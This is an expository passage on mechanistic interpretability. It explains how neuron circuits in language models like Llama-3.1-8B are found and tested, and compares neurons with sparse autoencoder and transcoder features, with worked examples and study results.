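The search needs a number that measures the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, a common choice is m, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Ablating one neuron at a time would show how much each contributes to m, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons. Attribution estimates all their effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which m changes with each neuron's activation:

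score = (activation on this input − activation on a comparison input) × (change in m per unit of activation)

The comparison input is usually the same sentence with a singular subject. If no such sentence is available, researchers can compare with an activation of zero, so the score is just activation times gradient. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Neuron | Activation after "keys" | Activation after "key" | Gradient | Score against "key" | Score against zero |
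|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron B has the same activation for both subjects, so it carries no information about which verb is right. It scores zero when its activation is compared with its activation for "key", but ranks first when its activation is compared with zero. The highest-scoring neurons form the candidate circuit.

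The score is only an estimate, because the gradient may change as the activation does. Suppose neurons P and Q both have an activation of 1, and m = 1 − ReLU(1 − P − Q). Here m rises with P + Q until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At P = Q = 1 the gradient is zero, so both neurons score zero, even though removing both would lower m from 1 to 0.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used a more accurate method, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two activations. If P and Q rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron scores ½.

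*RelP* (2025) describes a newer method that needs only one gradient calculation. It treats each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number, the ratio of the function's output to its input. For example, Llama's activation function, SiLU, outputs −0.28 for an input of about −1.28. Its curve is flat there, so an ordinary gradient would assign no credit to anything that contributed to the input, while RelP uses the ratio, 0.22. RelP still fails for P and Q, because a ReLU that outputs zero has a ratio of zero.

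### Testing a candidate circuit

A high score is a reason to test a neuron by intervening on it. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for verb agreement in pythia-1b, a small open model. They measured the log of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. This averaged 3.48 in the intact model, which corresponds to the right verb being about 32 times as likely.

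To test whether the circuit was necessary, they replaced its activations with their averages over many sentences. The log ratio fell from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78%.

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they kept the sentence unchanged but replaced the circuit's activations with those from a version with the subject's number reversed. A complete switch to the other verb would have moved the log ratio from 3.48 to −3.48. It moved to −2.29, so the circuit's sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

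Marks and colleagues used a different test of sufficiency, in which the circuit has to work while everything outside it is held at its average:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m for the full model − m with nothing intact)

If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with nothing intact and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9.

In the pythia-1b circuit, ten neurons respond strongly to plural subjects, the attention head carries this information to the position before the verb, and eight later neurons adjust the scores of the verb forms. Some of those eight push towards the wrong form. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. But Yao and colleagues chose and pruned its neurons partly by hand, and they left out the first MLP layer because removing it damages the model too broadly.

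The size of a circuit also changes during training. Yao and colleagues followed pythia-1b and ten training runs of a smaller model. All of them learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but in most runs the number of neurons needed for half the effect kept falling long afterwards. In pythia-1b, a different attention head also became the main one, and many of the same neurons came to work through it.

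### Why neuron circuits once looked much larger

Marks and colleagues found that neurons were a poor basis for circuits. In a model with 70 million parameters, fewer than 100 units from sparse autoencoders explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

However, they used "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's output or of the residual stream, whether or not an activation function had been applied to it. Nothing in the architecture makes features line up with most of those coordinates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in Llama-3.1-8B with MLP activations, which are neurons in the sense used here. At the same faithfulness, circuits made of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates.

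The remaining gap came from the attribution method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits, but with RelP they were about the same size. Counting a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it matters, around 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and around 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Gemma models.

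This result removes one of the main reasons to think researchers must replace neurons before tracing circuits. It applies only to the MLP layers, because the attention layers ran normally during these tests.

The connections are harder to simplify than the neurons. Arora and colleagues scored each connection by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the gradient of the later neuron, blocking any paths through the MLP layers between them. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Nobody could read that many connections as they could the three inputs used to explain InceptionV1's car detector. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

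### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement depends on one property of one word, so Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step. They asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Earlier work had traced these steps in another model with transcoders, wider networks trained to imitate its MLP layers.

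For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. The team picked 23 of these that had meaningful machine-written descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

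These results show that the groups can influence the answer, but not that the 23 neurons explain how the model normally produces it. The team chose these neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 may contribute much of the computation. Multiplying an activation by −4 can also push a neuron to a value it never reaches on ordinary text.

A test of one "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it used smaller changes and all 50 questions. The team scaled the neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value. On most questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

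### An addition circuit in one layer

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies a group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose joint computation is unusually clear. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

To show this, the team copied part of the residual stream from month questions into ordinary addition problems. When they copied from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both mean September.

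The addition happens mainly in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues picked out the neurons there that write most strongly to the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. There were 28 of them, or 0.2% of the layer. They then set either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero:

| Task | Accuracy of the full model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
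| Adding numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

All the other layers ran normally, so the 28 neurons account for most of what layer 18 contributes to addition but not the whole calculation. When only these neurons remained, most of the new errors involved large numbers. The team chose the cutoff for including a neuron by eye, and that cutoff probably excluded some neurons needed for large sums.

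Separate groups of neurons compute the sum's remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The sum is 14, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers, such as 13 or 15.

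The model represents each remainder as a position on a circle, which takes at least two numbers. In a simplified example, one neuron's activation is the horizontal coordinate and another's is the vertical one. For division by 10, a remainder of 4 is four tenths of the way round the circle, so the activations are cos 144° = −0.81 and sin 144° = 0.59. A remainder of 6 gives −0.81 and −0.59. The first neuron alone can't distinguish a sum ending in 4 from one ending in 6, but the pair can. In Llama, six neurons represent the circle for division by 5, and their combined output indicates the answer.

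A researcher who looked only at text could easily misread these neurons. One of them responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00", because the sums, 13, 13 and 33, all end in 3. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in the chat model that contributes almost only when a sum ends in 7. Its machine-written description mentions years, US presidents and historical timelines.

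The evidence that the model uses these circles is good but incomplete. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to reliably change the answer by moving the sum to another position on them. They take this to mean that these features may not fully determine what later layers do.

### Finding circuits without choosing a task

All of these studies started from a task that a person had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they scored the neurons at the last token and kept the top five in each of the first 30 layers.

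They then built a graph connecting neurons that appear together in these lists more often than chance would predict. Two neurons that each appear for 1% of the prompts would appear together about 1,000 times by chance. To connect them, the team required a count at least eight standard deviations above that, or about 1,250. They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with many connections to each other and few to the rest. Because the best group size varies, they ran the algorithm at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

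Shilov and colleagues tested each community on new prompts. They used the KL divergence to measure how much an intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the model was certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means a fall to about 82% (assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice). A community had to pass three tests in the same set of layers.

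The clearest example is a group of six neurons in six layers that makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel sound after "an". The team tested it on 8,000 prompts that end in "an":

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Required KL divergence | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the community necessary? | The six neurons | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Is it sufficient? | All but the six and four "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |
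| Do the layers matter? | All but the four "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |

The last test is included because any community would look sufficient in layers the model didn't need. The "always on" neurons are among the most important for more than 20% of prompts, much like neuron B in the invented example. Arora and colleagues had also excluded 12 such neurons from their circuits by hand.

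These six layers contain 86,016 neurons, yet ten can preserve the prediction well. Removing only the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers, possibly because the remaining neurons still promote words that fit the meaning but not the article. Without the six, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential".

Other communities choose between "is" and "are" after "there", close brackets, copy a name from earlier in the text, or multiply numbers.

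### Neurons that can replace one another

The "an" community also shows why removing one neuron at a time can be misleading. Shilov and colleagues kept every possible subset of its six neurons, with the rest of the six layers switched off except for the "always on" neurons. Over 100 prompts, the average KL divergence was as follows:

| Community neurons removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
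| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All but the strongest | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron performs most of the task when it is the only one left, but a researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, as with P and Q. Shilov and colleagues compare this to redundant voting. In the community that copies names, however, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

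Redundancy of this kind may be why removing one French neuron from a large Pythia model barely raised its loss on French text.

A related problem is self-repair, in which components that had little effect become important once others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing the main circuit and then checking which other components matter more than before. A circuit traced in an intact model may therefore not explain how the model behaves once that circuit is disabled, and deleting the neurons behind an unwanted behaviour may not stop the behaviour.

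The effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for singular subjects and 3 for plural ones. Setting it to 4 removes the information about number, but setting it to 0 takes it far past the plural value and may push the model towards a plural verb more strongly than any real sentence would. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats an ablation as a dose whose size depends on the replacement value.

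Studies differ on how much the method of replacing neuron activations changes the results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that neuron circuits were, on average, about equally necessary whether their activations were set to the mean or to zero. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested every subset of particular neuron groups, found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs. An average over many circuits can look stable even if the result for one group depends heavily on the method.

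### Small circuits of polysemantic neurons

The neurons in a small circuit can be polysemantic. In the invented layer from earlier, 500 neurons represent 1,000 features, and each feature uses five neurons. A task that depends on two features has a circuit of at most ten neurons, yet each neuron helps represent ten features on average. The circuit looks easy to interpret because the task's sentences don't contain the other features.

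Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit contains neurons of both kinds. One responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on a range of Russian nouns and pronouns. Its positive and negative activations may each have a reasonably clear meaning, but the English test sentences could reveal only part of what the neuron does.

Circuit size therefore can't settle Linsefors's dispute with those who believe MLP neurons are in superposition, but it shows that a model can carry out some computations without spreading them over thousands of neurons.

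The "an" community comes closer to having one meaning as a group. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an". But any of the six neurons could still have other roles. The Leiden algorithm can't show that a neuron belongs to two communities, because at any one setting it assigns each neuron to only one.

Reading the weights of a circuit therefore still requires checking each neuron on a much wider range of text. The group's effect may be enough for a narrower purpose, such as predicting how disabling the circuit will affect agreement.

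### Why most prompts have no known circuit

Shilov and colleagues' communities passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. Requiring passes in at least four layers lowered the share to 8.7%, and requiring at least twelve lowered it to 3.3%. With communities limited to 16 neurons, the share for at least one layer was still 6.7%.

Some of this coverage would arise by chance. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the team shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each neuron in its layer and each community the same size. The shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, while the real ones covered about 10%. The real communities therefore capture something about how neurons work together, but the 10.3% should be compared with chance coverage rather than with zero.

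"Covered" is also a modest standard, because a prompt counts if a community explains what one layer contributes, even if the rest of the prediction is unexplained. Many of the behaviours are simple, too. When a language model sorted the communities found at one setting, it classed 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other", another 20% as mostly suppressing particular words, and only 4% as involving retrieval or computation.

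The method itself may account for many of the gaps:

- It looks only at the last token, so it can't find a circuit that reads "Dallas" at one position and produces "Austin" at another.
- It leaves out the last two layers, where attribution was spread over more neurons.
- It can miss neurons that matter. When the team used the same scores to look for Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons, only 17 were among the top 40 for ordinary addition.
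- A behaviour that is rare in the ten million prompts may not leave enough connections in the graph.

The other possibility is that many computations use more neurons than the limit of 128. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model may reserve small groups of neurons for frequent jobs that need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket, because this reduces interference. This would fit the toy networks, in which common and important features kept their own neurons the longest. But frequent jobs are also the easiest for this method to find, so we can't tell from the communities found so far how much of the model works this way.

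## What learned dictionaries add to neurons, and what they do not

The neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic, so finding them doesn't always tell a researcher what they represent. Since 2023, researchers have usually addressed this by training a second network, most often a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, that rewrites a layer's activations using a much longer list of directions, called a dictionary. Both kinds of network can find features that no single neuron shows, but many of the features they find are essentially single neurons.

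### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes in a layer's activations, x, and passes them through a hidden layer that usually has many more units than the original layer has neurons. Unit i computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where eᵢ holds the unit's input weights, and b and cᵢ are biases. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x as a sum of directions, one per unit:

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

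Each direction dᵢ has a length of 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared error term in the loss penalizes inaccurate copies of the input. The rest of the loss is an L1 penalty on the units' activity, weighted by λ, and a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer units at a time.

The toy network that fits three features into two neurons shows how this can help. Feature A produces activations of (1, 1), B produces (1, 0) and C produces (0, 1), so both neurons are polysemantic. Suppose an autoencoder has three units with directions (0.71, 0.71), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can reconstruct A's pattern exactly with either the unit for A at 1.41 or the units for B and C at 1 each. The total activity is 1.41 with the first option and 2 with the second, so the penalty is lower when the autoencoder uses the unit for A. Its input weights can select that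 unit in the same way that the toy network's output layer already separates the three patterns.

The penalty would favour the same answer even if the network had no feature A and (1, 1) only meant that B and C were both present. If B and C often occurred together, a separate unit for the pair would reduce activity. The autoencoder's training doesn't depend on how later layers use the activations. Researchers usually call its units features, but "learned features" is safer because they still have to show that the network uses them.

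Newer designs limit activity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k most active units for each input, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets to zero any unit whose activation is below a learned threshold.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 learned features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) made the method popular. The team studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations. The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 learned features, about 460 of which never or almost never fired.

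One member of the team rated neurons and learned features without knowing which was which. The 412 samples came from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. The median neuron scored 0, while the median sample from a learned feature scored 12. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is too large to explain by one rater's taste, but the result comes from one very small model.

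One learned feature fired on Arabic script. Arabic text makes up only 0.13% of the training data, but it accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When each neuron's top 20 examples were checked, Arabic appeared in only one example across all the neurons. The neuron that best tracked the feature responded to many non-English languages. The feature's direction had sizeable components along 27 neurons, so a researcher who labelled neurons one by one would have missed it.

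The dictionary missed some of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from its MLP layer. With a dictionary of 131,072 learned features, it kept 94.5%.

### How a transcoder works

Labelling learned features doesn't yet explain how an MLP layer computes one from another. Every neuron in between may carry part of the effect, and how much it passes on depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing the layer. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes in the MLP layer's input and learns to produce the layer's output:

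z = ReLU(Ex + c), T(x) = Dz + b

Its training minimises

|MLP(x) − T(x)|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Each learned feature now has an input direction, a row of E, and an output direction, a column of D. The direct effect of feature i on feature j in a later layer is

(activation of i) × (output direction of i · input direction of j)

If the dot product is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 4, feature i adds 2 to the input of feature j. The dot product is a fixed weight, even though the activation depends on the text, and a researcher can read it in the same way as the weights of InceptionV1's car detector.

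As a test, Dunefsky and colleagues explained features in GPT-2 small without looking at any text that activated them. For one feature, they followed the weights back to earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fired on semicolons inside academic citations. The examples that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess.

They also studied how the model continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. In one MLP layer, a few transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching them took many more neurons. But they ranked neurons by how much their activations varied, which is a rough guide to importance. Later work with better attribution found neuron circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that were about as small as autoencoder circuits.

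In a blind test, the team could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, a difference too small to show that either kind is more interpretable. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reported a significant advantage for transcoders.

### Good scores from random networks

An interpretability score should be low for an untrained network if it shows that a dictionary has found what a network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each learned feature, then used the description to judge which tokens activated it. The trained and random versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, scored about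 the same.

The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the model fresh random noise in place of each token, so they still measured something. The likely reason is that a random network normally turns the same word into similar activations each time, and the noise removes that consistency. Without the noise, an autoencoder can learn a feature for the word "nature", and the description "the word nature" will be accurate. In the random models, most learned features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they covered more varied tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled their small model's weights and also found many single-word features, along with others that made little sense.

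In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They also built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

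In tests on real language models, forcing each learned direction to stay close to its random starting point lowered the average interpretability score only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87. The score for editing facts was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary training.

"Close" was loosely defined, though, and allowed a cosine similarity as low as 0.8, or a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction that turns this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the input weights completely, only about 30% of the learned features scored above 0.7. The results therefore show that these scores are weak evidence, but they don't show that trained dictionaries are random. The study did not test transcoders.

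Some measures did better in a similar check reported in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used photographs that people had labelled with concepts. Scores on two measures that match learned features to the labels dropped sharply for untrained autoencoders and random activations, as they should, while scores on another barely changed.

### Neurons that reappear as transcoder features

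A stricter test compares learned features with the parts of the layer they are supposed to explain. *Sparse MLP Distillation*, an early forum post, reported that some units in a sparse copy of an MLP layer simply reproduced the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how common this is in open models.

Most current open models have gated neurons, which multiply two numbers. One weight vector, the gate, gives a number g for each input, and another, the "up" vector, gives a number u. The activation is σ(g) × u, where σ(g) is close to zero when g is negative and close to g when g is large and positive. With SiLU as σ, g = 3 and u = 2 give an activation of about 5.7, while g = 3 and u = −2 give about −5.7. If g is −3, the activation is close to zero for both values of u.

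Strong activations therefore usually require a positive g, and their sign is the sign of u. The positive pole detects inputs that point along gate + up, and the negative pole detects those along gate − up. If the gate and up vectors have the same length, these directions are perpendicular, so the poles detect different things. The poles also push the residual stream in opposite directions. This is why Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each pole as a separate unit.

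They also keep only the strongest poles for each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer, and set the rest to zero. Most gated neurons activate slightly on every token, whereas a transcoder feature is usually off. After this pruning, the MLP layer works like a narrow transcoder, with an input direction and an output direction for each pole.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose two directions both closely match those of one neuron pole. The cosine similarity had to exceed 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so matches this close don't happen by chance.

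With the 0.7 cutoff, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of the active features in the second half of the model across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with a median of 51%. In the first half, the median was 27%. With the 0.6 cutoff, at a single layer two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, the share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Neuron features make up much less of the dictionary itself, often under 10%, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other learned features.

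A neuron feature is not an exact copy of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder may have kept only some of the neuron's meanings.

### Which learned features survive retraining

If a learned feature reflects something in the layer, it should reappear when researchers train the transcoder again from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that matched between runs:

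| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 94% of neuron features reappeared in the other run, compared with about 9% of other features. In the largest, the figures were 91% and about 1%. Making the dictionary 32 times as large added only about 12,000 stable features, meaning features that both runs found. The largest dictionary has 22,000 stable features, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, but only about half of these stable features are neuron features.

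Part of the reason is that many learned features hardly moved during training. In the TopK transcoders, the input directions of neuron features ended up unrelated to their random starting points, but those of other features kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. When the researchers started the input directions at neurons instead, 92% stayed fairly close to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoder reached about the same loss. Very different dictionaries can therefore imitate the layer about equally well, so we can't tell which one is right from accuracy alone.

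JumpReLU transcoders are an exception. With a dictionary of 262,000, about 67,000 learned features reappeared, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. That leaves more than 50,000 stable features that no single neuron explains. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these features but do not account for them. Their abstract's claim that only neuron features have a stable link to the MLP layer is therefore too strong for transcoders in general.

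### Matching the layer's response to small changes

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs while relying on different features than the layer does. Suppose a layer computes its output from wheels alone, but wheels and windows always appear together in the training data. A transcoder could use windows instead and make no errors on that data, but its output would be wrong if only the wheels changed.

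Such differences appear in the Jacobian, a table of how much each of the layer's outputs changes when each input changes slightly. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real one was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other learned features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, pruned neurons did as well as the full transcoder or better.

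The test doesn't automatically favour single neurons. If four neurons with perpendicular directions were equally active, a learned feature that combined them in the same proportions for input and output would score as well as any one of them. Most of the other features evidently don't combine neurons this way. But the test covers only small changes to the input, and a feature could still matter for large ones.

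Interventions on an addition circuit gave less clear results. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, where Feucht and colleagues had found 28 addition neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski identified 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that best matched neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider those 24 to be artifacts of training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points, so they may act as backups, like the redundant neurons that select a word after "an".

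### Where neurons do better and where transcoders do

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLP layers with pruned neurons or with transcoders and checked how well the model worked. Pruned neurons did badly until the researchers added a trained linear correction to each layer's output. The model's predictions were then closer to the original model's, measured by KL divergence, than they were with transcoders, although transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately.

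Both results can be true because an error affects predictions only if later layers respond to it. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs evidently makes little difference to the next token. The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because the correction was trained partly to reduce the divergence that the test measures, while transcoders are normally trained only to imitate a layer.

The interpretability test was a sorting task. A language model is given ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and must classify a new passage as belonging to one of the two units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but clearly worse when they came from the whole range. This fits both Bricken and colleagues' low ratings, which covered the whole range, and Cammarata's high estimates, which relied on strong activations.

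Neurons did slightly better than transcoder features in sparse probing. Averaged over 113 tasks, the best single neuron pole detected a concept at least as well as the best single transcoder feature in all eight models.

Circuits traced through neurons were also useful, though they were less complete than those traced through the best transcoders. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found 41 neurons linked to apology and distress. Reversing and enlarging these neurons' outputs cut the share of conversations in which the model seemed distressed from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks did not measurably change.

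### Word pairs

Transcoders had their clearest advantage on word pairs such as "social security", which Gurnee and colleagues had found were spread across several polysemantic neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to 1,500 pairs. For each pair, they chose the unit in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the pair appeared in the passage that activated that unit most strongly.

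| Model | Unit | Pairs that appear in the unit's top passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neuron | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Feature from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neuron | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Feature from a plain TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Feature from a TopK transcoder with a nested training objective | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neuron in a routed expert | 20.1% |

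The neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1 on the usual measure, which scores how well they distinguish the right pairs from near misses. Yet almost none responded most strongly to the pair it had detected.

The 75.6% applies to one family of transcoders. The figures for Qwen are much lower, so the result depends strongly on training. The plain Qwen transcoder detected pairs about as well as the nested one but rarely had a separate feature for a pair. It is also unclear whether Gemma itself represents each pair as a unit, or whether the transcoder only combines into one feature what several neurons represent together.

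The last row comes from a mixture-of-experts model whose routed experts have about 90,000 neurons per layer, almost nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B, so more of them can specialise in rare things. This fits the toy networks, where a shortage of neurons was one reason features shared them. A dictionary also has less to add when neurons are already specialised. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on a 131,584-neuron layer of a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, and its features matched only about a quarter of the neurons. They advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer, which in practice rules out using them on such models.

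### How three neurons represent "red"

A single example shows what a neuron-by-neuron account can miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word "красное", which means "red". In layer 22, three neurons stood out:

| Neuron | What activates it strongly | Activation on "красное" |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | Colour words and the word "color" | 8.0 |
| 5039 | "Red", but also "transparent", "visible" and "display" | 5.3 |
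| 10102 | Similar-looking words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" | 1.4 |

None of these neurons means "red". But other colour words don't usually activate neuron 5039, and "transparent" doesn't usually activate neuron 7405, so the two together are far more specific than either alone. As a simplified example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(n₅₀₃₉ + n₇₄₀₅ − 9). For "красное" it outputs 5.3 + 8.0 − 9 = 4.3. The unit outputs zero if "blue" activates only neuron 7405, at 8, or if "transparent" activates only neuron 5039, at 6.

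One of their TopK transcoders learned features much like this. Two of these features had only the word "red" among their strongest examples. The output direction of one was roughly 0.68 times that of neuron 5039 plus 0.38 times that of neuron 7405, with small contributions from two neurons for letter patterns such as "R" and "rid". This mixture had a similarity of 0.85 to the learned feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Strong activations of neuron 5039 that coincided with activations of the "red" features clustered separately from those for "transparent" and "visible".

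A circuit made of neurons would still include all three, so it would not be wrong. But a researcher who labelled each one separately would find colours, visibility and a spelling pattern, and might not see that together they represent "red". The evidence comes from only one prompt, and the Gemma Scope transcoder represented the same word with three neuron features instead.

Resolving such a mixture may not require a dictionary. For 50 neurons in the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group each neuron's activations by which other neurons were active at the same time. A language model that saw examples from two of a neuron's clusters assigned a new example to the right one 93% of the time, compared with 94% for clusters based on one of their transcoders.

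## Training networks so that features fall on neurons

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to look for better units to describe a network without changing the network itself. They can instead change how the network is built or trained so that its features line up with neurons. They have tried changing the neurons' starting biases, the activation function, the number of neurons that can fire at once and the number of connections each neuron has. All four changes can make neurons easier to read, but some greatly increase the computation needed to run a network, and at least one seems to have hidden some features instead of aligning them with neurons.

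### Starting with negative biases

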